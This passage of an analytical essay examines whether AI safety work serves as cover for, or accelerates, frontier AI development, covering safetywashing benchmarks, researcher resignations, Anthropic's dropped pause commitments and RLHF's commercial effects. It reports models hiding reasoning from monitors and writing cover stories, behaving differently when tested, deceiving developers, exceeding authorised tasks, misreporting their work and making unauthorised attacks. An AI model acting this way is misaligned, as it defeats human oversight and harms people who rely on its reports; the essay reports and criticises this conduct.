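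If a judge orders a model withdrawn, a company that runs it on its own servers can cut off access the same day, but a developer that has published the weights can't recall the copies already on thousands of private computers. Under a law like Anthropic's draft, the government could effectively stop an open-weight model only before its release. A revenue exemption might not protect small developers if the rule applied to any model with dangerous capabilities, regardless of its developer's size.

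Opponents of SB 1047 feared, among other things, that it would make developers responsible for versions of their models that others had modified, and that developers would stop publishing weights as a result. Legislators responded by limiting the shutdown requirement to copies under the developer's control. SB 53 doesn't prohibit publishing weights.

Companies that sell access to private models would gain if a stricter law reduced the supply of free ones. Their gain wouldn't prove regulatory capture, because open-weight developers are at a disadvantage for the same reason their models pose a safety problem, which is that nobody can recall a published model or stop a user from removing its safeguards. A law that restricted publication only when independent tests had found a dangerous capability would have a plausible public purpose. A law that required approval for every set of weights, including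 those of models too weak to help an attacker, would protect companies with private models from competition without making anyone safer.

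## Safety work as cover for continued development

Safety work may benefit an AI company just by persuading people to let it carry on, even if no favourable law results. Social scientists call this legitimation, the process that makes an activity acceptable to those who could stop it. For an AI company, those people include legislators, investors and its own staff. A safety team, published tests or a written framework can reassure all of them, whether or not it makes a model less dangerous.

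Safety work can make continued AI development seem more legitimate, and that legitimacy may be deserved. An engineer's certificate persuades people to drive over a bridge, and they are right to trust it if the bridge is sound. Safety work does harm when it increases people's trust in AI more than it makes AI safer.

Suppose an official will block any model that she thinks has more than a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster. A company has built one that she knows has a 10 per cent chance. The company's safety team then adds filters that reduce the chance to 8 per cent, and publishes a report that convinces her it is 3 per cent. She approves the model. The team has made the model less dangerous, but the public now faces an 8 per cent risk from a model that she would otherwise have blocked.

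If the official had no power to block the model, the public would have faced a 10 per cent risk without the filters, and the team's work would be a clear gain. The charge depends on whether anyone would otherwise have stopped the company. Congress has passed no licensing law, so for most American models so far, probably no one would have. Reassurance matters more for decisions people have yet to make, such as whether to pass a stricter law or take a job at a frontier lab.

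Safety claims can mislead an official equally whether or not anyone intends it. Safetywashing means presenting work that does little for safety, such as ordinary capability gains, as safety progress. A company does this deliberately if it credits its safety programme for a better safety test score that it knows came only from making the model larger. But honest researchers can also give false reassurance. For years they have monitored models by having them write out their reasoning before acting. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If so, written reasoning that looks harmless is much weaker evidence of safety than it used to be. Penalties for misleading claims might deter deliberate safetywashing, but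 only better methods would help with honest mistakes.

### What safety benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare models. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether common safety benchmarks measure safety or just general ability. If a benchmark mostly measures ability, a company can train a larger model and advertise its higher score as progress on safety.

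They worked in three steps:

1. They collected models' scores on twelve benchmarks of general ability, which included school mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. They rescaled each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that none would count for more because its scores were more spread out.
2. They used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted sum of scores on which the models differ most. If *B*ᵢⱼ is model *i*'s rescaled score on benchmark *j* and *w*ⱼ is that benchmark's weight, the model's capability score is the sum of *B*ᵢⱼ × *w*ⱼ over all twelve benchmarks.
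3. They ranked the models by capability score and by their score on a safety benchmark, reversing some safety scores so that higher always meant safer. They then calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

The main analysis covered 26 chat models, which developers had trained to follow instructions. Ren and colleagues also tested 27 base models, which had not had that training. The capability score accounted for 70.8 per cent of the variation between chat models on the twelve benchmarks, and 78.3 per cent for base models. Mixtral 8x22B, one of the strongest chat models, scored 4.85, and a small Qwen model scored −7.56. Ren and colleagues separately compared safety scores with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, for the 21 chat models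 that had compute estimates.

An example with five invented models shows how the rank correlation works. Rank 1 is the most capable or the safest.

| Model | Capability rank | Safety rank | Difference | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

When there are no ties, the correlation is 1 − 6*S* / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *S* is the sum of the squared differences and *n* is the number of models. Here *S* is 2 and *n* is 5, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. Anyone who knew how capable these models were could predict their safety ranking almost perfectly.

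To judge what counts as a high correlation, Ren and colleagues compared the capability benchmarks with one another and found an average correlation of 67.5 per cent. A safety benchmark that correlates this strongly with capability is hard to distinguish from another capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40 per cent as low.

Two popular measures of alignment had high correlations with capability and compute. MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to 80 multi-turn questions, had a correlation of 78.7 per cent with capability and 79.8 per cent with compute. For Chatbot Arena, in which people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, the figures were 62.1 and 61.5 per cent. Both are meant to show how well a model satisfies human preferences, and people prefer an assistant that gets things right.

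Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks rose with general ability. More capable models tended to do worse on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and on the risk that a model could help someone make weapons. The weapons result is unsurprising, since a model that knows more biology will usually know more about pathogens too.

### What a high correlation does not prove

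Suppose developers find a technique that adds 20 points to the safety score of every model in the table. All five are safer, but their ranks don't change and the correlation is still 0.9. The method compares models with one another, so it can miss an improvement they all share.

A rank correlation also ignores the size of the differences. The safety scores in the table might range from 40 to 90 or from 50.1 to 50.5, and only in the first case could a company present the gain from a more capable model as a large one.

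The result also depends on what developers have tried so far. If someone applied a new safety technique only to model E, the least capable of the five, and E became the safest, the other models would each drop one place in the safety ranking. The sum of the squared differences would rise to 22 and the correlation would fall from 0.9 to −0.1, making the same benchmark look independent of capability. With 26 models, one exception would change the correlation much less, but a high correlation may still reflect a lack of good safety techniques as well as a flaw in the benchmark.

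A safety gain can be real even when the benchmark correlates highly with general capabilities. A model that misunderstands fewer instructions will cause fewer accidents, as Ren and colleagues accept. They object to crediting safety research with an improvement that would have come anyway. They also caution that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. A benchmark that produced random scores would have a correlation near zero.

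These results show that companies can safetywash, but not how often they do. To show that a particular company had done so, a critic would have to find a safety claim it based on such a benchmark and check whether a similarly capable model without the safety work would have scored about the same.

The models in the study are also old, and some later safety tests don't reward capability in this way. In September 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) says it created false identities to deceive developers and put malicious code into open-source projects. A developer can't expect to pass a test like this just by training a more capable model.

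A different weakness of such tests is that a good result may only mean that the model recognised the test and behaved better than it would elsewhere. The model often appeared to know that it was in a simulation. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment testing team, still found the behaviour concerning, because the model was unsure whether it was in a simulation and attacked even targets it had described as real. A bad result is therefore informative even if the model suspects a test.

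### Staying at a frontier lab

Safety researchers who work at a company give it the apparent approval of people who understand the danger, which is harder to fake than the benchmark results it can publish. The field is divided over whether they should work at frontier labs at all, and the argument became much more public in the autumn of 2026.

Anthropic's case for being at the frontier assumes that somebody will build powerful AI. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that holding back would deprive people of the technology's benefits or leave it to authoritarian states, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic had therefore sought "a middle way" of building carefully, succeeding commercially and getting companies to compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top". His November essay adds the premise that the odds of disaster depend on what safeguards developers add,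 how carefully they train a model and whether they are willing to hold it back. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds.

The conclusion follows if competitors would build similar systems anyway, Anthropic's example or influence makes those systems safer, and Anthropic does not speed up the race enough to cancel the benefit. In the September essay, Amodei says that investing in risk prevention is no longer enough and that companies must slow the growth of capabilities, which weakens the case somewhat. If the race to the top had worked as he hoped, a slowdown might not have been necessary. He could answer that the race would have been worse without Anthropic, but nobody can check that.

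Individual researchers have a similar argument for staying. If they leave, someone less careful may take their place. Staying also gives them access to unreleased models and far more computing power than any university has. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, has stayed and spoken openly. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when Jacob Coxon resigned in September, Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was right and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Such an admission from a senior employee is hard to reconcile with a company-wide effort to make the work look safe. It also undermines the reassurance that outsiders might otherwise take from his job.

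The benefit of a safety researcher staying at an AI company depends on how much better she does the job than her replacement would. If she finds ten serious flaws a year and her replacement would find eight, her staying means two more flaws are found each year. She has to weigh that benefit against whatever her reputation adds to the company's ability to recruit staff, raise money and avoid regulation.

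### The case for leaving

Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that they cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. He denied that his warning was a marketing stunt.

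He told *Time* that there was an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among his colleagues, who accepted the race and tried only to make their own work as safe as possible. If that is accurate, the researchers may be improving individual projects without using their influence over whether the company should go ahead. That would weaken the argument for staying, which rests largely on that influence.

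*Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) similarly describes safety researchers who feel that their companies are trapped in a race. Joe Benton, who left the team shortly before Coxon resigned, writes that many of his former colleagues are terrified of the systems they are building and that competition pushes every frontier lab to spend too little on safety. Both men had decided to leave, so they may have noticed the fatalism more than people who were content to stay. An anonymous survey could ask safety staff whether they had ever got a project delayed or cancelled, which would show how much influence they have.

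On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio addressed an open letter to researchers who had trained under him or on his work. Bengio (2026) admits that for years he played down the arguments that his research was unsafe, because he needed to believe that he could continue it. He suggests that people at the frontier labs may be doing the same. He grants that they have real reasons to stay, including access to information and resources, but argues that the companies' safety work isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He concludes that "if you truly prioritize safety", it is time to leave.

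Bengio offers his readers an alternative. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal that is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he writes that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. This makes his advice more practical, but it also gives him a stake in whether readers follow it, since he says LawZero needs people like them.

The argument about replacements is much weaker against a mass departure than against a single resignation. A company can replace one safety researcher with someone nearly as good, so her departure changes little. If it lost fifty in a month, it might have to hire people who found three flaws a year where their predecessors found ten. Its models would probably become more dangerous, at least for a time, but investors and officials would also be much less likely to believe that the company had the danger under control. Bengio's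 advice makes most sense if their doubts would slow the company down, since otherwise he would be asking the most careful people to leave the most dangerous projects.

Benton chose a job that avoids some of this difficulty. He was joining METR, an independent evaluator of the risks of AI systems, because he doubts that governments will restrain AI while only the companies can see how fast it is advancing. An independent evaluator doesn't profit from the models it tests, but it can still give false reassurance if a company controls what the evaluator sees or can ignore an unfavourable result.

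### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its safety pledges and racing to build AI that can improve itself, and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". Its signatories think Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, but they single out Anthropic because it presents itself as the safe one.

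The signatories disagree about nearly everything else. They include Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; Émile Torres, who campaigns against the movements that critics call TESCREAL; Guillaume Verdon, who co-founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible; and Huw Price, who had defended taking extinction seriously in his reply to *Nature*. A coalition this broad is hard to dismiss as a single interest group, but some of its members would like Anthropic to stop, while others probably object to its influence over rules that might slow them down.

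Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, co-authored *Safetywashing*, and the center organised the extinction statement that Amodei signed in 2023. Some of the same safety researchers have therefore made both the academic and political versions of the charge.

*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists three accusations from the center's announcement. The center says that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, and that the company lobbied to weaken safety bills. It also says that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards that more capable models require.

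A company can consistently warn about a technology and try to build it first if it believes that others will build it less carefully. The statement doesn't answer that argument. Its sentence about a "safe AI company" is also ambiguous. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a mixed assessment published three weeks earlier, observes that a company can be the best available option and still not be good enough. Amodei could accept that the best option may not be good enough, since he has called for the whole industry to slow down.

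The dropped commitment is more serious. A company gains trust as soon as it publishes a promise to pause, but gives up nothing until a model becomes dangerous enough to trigger the pause. It can therefore use the promise to attract employees and investors, then withdraw it before having to pause. This would falsely reassure people even if everyone at the company had meant to keep the promise.

Judging by Amodei's general position, Anthropic may have changed the policy because less careful competitors might overtake it if it paused alone, which he thinks would make everyone less safe. But the company also had competitors when it made the promise, and a commitment that lasts only until it becomes hard to keep doesn't protect anybody. Once Anthropic no longer intended to keep the promise, withdrawing it was probably better than letting it continue to reassure people, though those who had relied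 on it were wrong to do so either way.

### Do safety findings stop a release?

If safety work is only for show, its findings should never lead a company to give up anything that matters, and critics can check whether they do. Carmakers seldom cancel a car after its crash tests, and AI developers may likewise fix problems before the final test, so a test that has never stopped a release isn't necessarily a sham. A cancelled release is more informative, especially if cancelling it was expensive.

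OpenAI provided a good example in September 2026, when it cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company confirmed the decision after the *Wall Street Journal* reported it. According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, the model fell just short of the bar for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it was too deceptive and too willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, adds that it did worse than the previous model on a test of whether it stayed within its authorised task and another of whether it accurately reported what it had done.

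The decision had a commercial cost. Jackson notes that it came just before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. He expects people to dismiss it as a publicity stunt, but points to signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. The decision is good evidence against the claim that safety teams are purely decorative, because OpenAI's own staff tested the model, it failed, and the company gave up a product launch.

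However, OpenAI said it would build later versions of GPT-6 from the same base model while it worked on the failings, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. For customers, the cancellation therefore amounted to a delay of a few weeks. GPT-6 Astra, which had carried out the simulated attacks, stayed on sale. OpenAI also chose the tests, set the standard and decided what to do about the result. Jackson gives the company credit but thinks governments, not private firms, should decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

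Two months later, Mills reported that more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at Anthropic and OpenAI had described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that these models could be released safely. Some wanted to reserve future models for use inside the companies, while others wanted to stop training new ones. Researchers with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several employees thought that their executives no longer understood how serious the danger was.

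The people who spoke to Mills were anonymous, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. Their fears about what executives will do are also weaker evidence than decisions executives have already made. The account supports the companies in one respect, because they had not released the models in question. OpenAI told Mills it had adopted requirements that could slow its releases.

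But much of the danger arises before release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from an unreleased model. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and Jain had said that OpenAI wanted development to be safe inside the company as well as for users. A company could cancel every release on safety grounds and still train more powerful models, use them in its own research and lose control of one. So the GPT-6.1 decision shows that safety findings can stop a product, but it doesn't refute the charge that they provide cover for continued development.

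A delay to training would answer the charge that safety work is cover for continued development better than a pause in releases, because only a delay to training postpones the more powerful model itself. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pre-training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security (Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026)). Pre-training is the first and longest stage of training. Press accounts differ on what the company halted. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describe a delay to training. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes a pause in general releases. Anthropic could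 have done both.

The delay came less than two weeks after the statement against Anthropic, and nine months after the company dropped its commitment to pause. Anthropic can evidently still slow down by itself, but it now does so at its own discretion, and nobody outside the company can hold it to a particular condition or length of time.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news. If investors reward caution, executives have less reason to choose profit over safety. But we would also expect shares to rise if announcements of caution reassure people regardless of their effect on risk. We can't tell from a single day's trading which explanation is right, and the price may have risen for some other reason.

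Amodei also promised that for 14 days after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model in research to make future models more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) says he thinks this is far too little. He imagines that Anthropic goes through six more generations of models between the start of rapid self-improvement and a dangerous level of ability. Six waiting periods would add 84 days. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near a cliff who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. Amodei calls the promise a first small step and an experiment. Unlike cancelling a launch, it does restrict what the company can do with a model it hasn't released.

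The larger disagreement is about when to stop. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes the essay as a step in the right direction but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He wants companies to pause research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate. Anthropic's promise is hard to test because it depends on what the company's leaders believe, and they have strong reasons to go on believing that safe development is possible. Bengio, who had no shareholders to satisfy, says he made the same mistake for years.

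A company could make such a promise testable. Before training a model, it would publish the results that would make it stop, and an outside evaluator would later judge whether they had occurred. If they had and the company carried on anyway, everyone would know that its safety work was cover. A company that did this alone would still face the commercial risk OpenAI faced in September, when some customers responded to a cancelled release by promising to move to a competitor.

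## How safety work can speed up AI development

A safety team may speed up AI development even if its findings stop a release. Its techniques can make models more useful, which attracts customers and investment. People who fear advanced AI can found or fund the companies that build it. Describing AI as a source of decisive power can make governments and companies hurry to get it first. These effects can occur independently, so each needs its own evidence.

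A capability spillover occurs when work meant to make AI safer also makes it more capable. The most disputed example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which helped turn language models into chatbots.

### Training with human feedback

Pre-training teaches a language model to predict text. If someone gives such a model a question, it may answer, but it may also continue with five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers typically use human feedback to turn it into an assistant in three steps:

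1. People write good answers to sample requests, and developers train the model to imitate them.
2. The model writes several answers to each new request, and people say which they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a second network that gives every answer a score. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two answers, the estimated probability that a person will prefer A is 1 / (1 + exp(*r*(B) − *r*(A))), where exp(*x*) means e to the power *x*. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit people's choices as closely as possible.
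3. The language model writes more answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to the version from step 1, since it might otherwise learn to produce nonsense that the reward model happens to score highly.

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, for example, the estimated probability that a person will prefer A is 0.73. The method suits goals that people can recognise but can't write down as a formula, such as being helpful. It also saves labour, because the reward model can score any number of answers once people have made enough comparisons.

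In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The smaller model contained hardly any more knowledge than GPT-3, but it was much better at doing what users asked, which makes a product worth paying for.

Safety researchers did much of the early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Paul Christiano (2023) writes in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that he first posted about the approach in 2015 and joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. According to an interview that Alexander quotes, the company's technical safety team then consisted of Christiano and Dario Amodei. Amodei persuaded him to use real human judgements instead of simulated ones. An early trial with language models didn't look promising enough to expand, but Geoffrey Irving started a larger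 team in 2018 that completed its first language project a year later. Christiano took over that team and refined the method, and colleagues then began to apply it to OpenAI's products.

He had never thought that human feedback would be enough. People find it hard to judge the consequences of what a capable system does, and a system might behave well until it was too late to correct it. He wanted a working version of the simple method so that researchers could study its failures and build better methods.

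### Did safety research bring ChatGPT forward?

ChatGPT was released in November 2022 and had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that training with human feedback was almost the only important difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, partly by setting off an arms race between Google and Microsoft.

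Christiano thought ChatGPT impressed people mainly because it was easy to use and because they hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. He thought they would have noticed soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out, and that training a model to imitate good conversations would have worked about as well.

Two OpenAI models allow a rough test of how much reinforcement learning from human feedback helped. text-davinci-002 learned by imitating the answers that reviewers had rated highest, while its successor, text-davinci-003, learned through a reward model and reinforcement learning. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement, and a commenter found ChatGPT much better at dialogue than 002. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the training method, because the models may have had different training data. Since 002 also depended on human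 ratings, these comparisons would understate the total contribution of human feedback.

Habryka found better evidence in February 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, became notorious for its hostility to users. He believed Microsoft had trained it with the next best method and called the result "economically unviable". But this evidence relied on an outsider's guess about Sydney's training. Another commenter pointed to Character.AI's popular chatbots, which seemed to rely mostly on prompts and training on dialogue, though he couldn't rule out that human feedback had shaped the underlying models.

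They also disagreed about whether somebody else would have developed the method. Habryka pointed out that no other lab focused on capabilities had built its own human-feedback system, apart from Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. Christiano replied that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have developed it or something equally good. Habryka thought that Schulman was himself motivated by safety and might have held back if somebody had warned him about the commercial effects. Christiano doubted it, because Schulman wanted to make useful things.

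Habryka and Christiano differed less in their estimates than in their arguments. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so the extra $10 billion in his estimate would be 2 to 5 per cent of it. Christiano was willing to accept that figure. He guessed that such an increase would bring advanced AI forward by a week or two, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year, and he put the effect of the whole ChatGPT release at one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the extra money would have three to five times the effect of average AI investment, because more of it would go directly into building general AI, and he allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race.

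Christiano first objected that if people credited every important event with such a large effect, the total would far exceed the actual variation in investment. He later corrected himself in Habryka's favour. The variances of independent causes add, so 100 independent causes that each move investment up or down by $10 billion produce a standard deviation of √(100 × 10²), or $100 billion, rather than $1 trillion. An effect of $10 billion is therefore more plausible than his objection implied.

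Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to human feedback, which implies that the method brought advanced AI forward by at least 4 to 8 weeks, without allowing for the possibility that others would have invented it. Christiano guessed that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, including early language-model training, had sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. Those last two figures are consistent, since 0.3 per cent of four years is about four days. Both men were guessing, and each had a position to defend. Even the higher estimate amounts to only months, and Habryka worried more that ChatGPT had drawn in Google and Microsoft, which would make AI harder to regulate.

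If others would have developed human-feedback training anyway, safety researchers did little harm by developing it first, but a commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* pointed out that they also did little good. Christiano replied that doing things sooner, and in a different way, matters a great deal. He is right, but that applies equally to the harm, because a technique that researchers make available two years early is available to product teams too.

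The defence therefore depends on what safety research gained in the meantime. Christiano argues that more ambitious methods, such as debate, use the same techniques as human feedback, and that researchers learn more from watching trained models fail than from arguing about failures in theory. He concedes that most of the follow-up methods didn't work well on models the size of GPT-3, so safety researchers could have waited for others to develop human feedback. He also thinks the better argument for harm is that people worried about safety helped train large language models at all.

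Christiano also argues that holding back useful techniques would only postpone progress. People would underestimate AI for longer, then rush to invest when they discovered what it could do. A commenter replied that people might use the delay to decide against rushing. Developers who are already short of time for safety tests have shown little sign of slowing down unprompted, but a government with several extra years might decide against rushing.

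### Interpretability, evaluations and Humanity's Last Exam

Some kinds of safety research are much less likely than others to make models more capable. In the series *Pragmatic AI Safety*, Hendrycks and a co-author assessed several kinds for this risk. They were wary of training models on what users like, because "humans prefer smarter models". They preferred research on honesty to research on truthfulness. An honest model only has to say what it believes, but a truthful one has to know the facts, so making a model more truthful usually makes it more accurate in general.

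Some researchers expected that making models averse to gaining power would slightly reduce their general ability. Such research would do almost nothing to advance AI capabilities, but they thought it would be hard to get anyone to use it, and doubted that any army would want it. Companies adopted human feedback quickly because it improved their products. They may not adopt a safety technique that makes their products worse unless a law requires it.

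Interpretability is harder to classify. Hendrycks and his co-author noted that a lie detector for models might make a model more capable by uncovering knowledge it has but doesn't normally use. Engineers can also copy a mechanism once they understand it. In 2022 Anthropic researchers described "induction heads", parts of a network that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and repeat what came after it. Later that year, Stanford researchers used a test based on this behaviour to design H3, a faster alternative to the transformer, the standard language model architecture. Interpretability research clearly helped capabilities research in this case, but that doesn't establish that frontier models arrived any sooner.

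Evaluations can spread useful information even when they don't change a model. In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR extensive access to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". A company also has commercial reasons to hide such evidence from its rivals. But if the danger was real, publishing the evidence would have given other developers some help. Because of the redactions, outsiders have to take much of METR's conclusion on trust.

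A test can also give developers a target. In January 2025 the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, published Humanity's Last Exam to give scientists and policymakers a common measure of AI's abilities. The exam has about 2,500 questions by specialists in subjects from classics to chemistry, and they kept only questions that the leading models of the time got wrong. Phan and colleagues, who introduced the exam, reported a best score of 8 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2 per cent using tools.

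The exam measures knowledge and reasoning, and a deceptive model can still do well on it. A higher score therefore shows a gain in capability rather than safety, and Hendrycks's center had helped create a prominent target for such gains. However, developers would have pursued these abilities without the exam, and models improved on many other hard tests in the same period. The exam is also small compared with the thousands of tasks and simulated settings in which Anthropic trains its models. It may have had more effect on competition, since companies advertise their scores. Researchers could test the exam's effect by checking whether models improved faster in the subjects it covers than in similar subjects it leaves out.

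### How much of AI progress comes from algorithms

Useful techniques from safety teams matter more to AI development if models improve through better algorithms as well as bigger computers. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that make these spillovers look more important. He wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the article. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource, because researchers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

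"Most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov observed in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that Anthropic's largest models may have used more. But a source outside the company supports the general point. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 or 80 per cent of AI progress to algorithms.

Here, "algorithms" often includes better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public training recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. They found that better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest models used 10¹⁹ operations, ten million times fewer than 10²⁶, so the proportions may differ at the frontier. They also studied only pre-training, not training on human feedback.

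Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models roughly indicate how much later training adds. Pre-training loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The capability index combines many benchmarks into a score that rises with capability.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

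The o3 model predicted text hardly any better than GPT-4o but scored 22 points higher on the index. Most of that gain presumably came from reinforcement learning after pre-training. This strengthens the case against human-feedback research, which helped make reinforcement learning a normal part of training language models. But safety researchers are at most partly responsible for these gains, because o1 and o3 learned largely from problems whose answers a computer could check, and reinforcement learning is decades older than the modern safety field.

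A small improvement in efficiency can save a surprising amount of time. Suppose effective compute, meaning compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, doubles every 26 weeks. A technique that makes training 5 per cent more efficient then provides log₂(1.05), or about 0.07, of a doubling, which is just under two weeks of progress. Everyone who learns the technique can use it at the same time, unlike a chip, which only one company can use at a time.

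Most spillovers will be worth less than this, since they improve only one of the things progress depends on. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI tools make engineers at one company 1.6 times as fast but AI progress as a whole only 1.15 or 1.2 times as fast, because progress also depends on experiments, compute and data.

A safety technique that makes training more efficient could also weaken safety rules that its inventors support, because some of those rules depend on how much compute is used in training. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to help decide which models they cover, and since June 2026 Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10²⁵. backslashN makes a similar point about proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computer clusters. If a dangerous model needs less compute, an unmonitored cluster may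 be big enough to train it.

### Founding the frontier labs

Safety concerns may have sped up AI more by helping to create companies than through any technique. Sam Altman wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", where AGI means AI with general human-level abilities. He said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman probably enjoyed the irony, since Yudkowsky wants to stop such companies, but the record supports much of what he wrote.

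Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. Legg already took the danger of AI seriously, and in 2011 he told LessWrong that it was his "number 1 risk for this century". He and Hassabis met the investor Peter Thiel through the Singularity Summit, a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute, and Thiel's fund became one of DeepMind's first backers. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype engineer, also invested, and later co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute.

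Safety writers influenced OpenAI more through their ideas than through their money. In February 2015, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and recommended Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Three months later, he told Elon Musk in an email, made public during their lawsuit, that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. They launched OpenAI that December.

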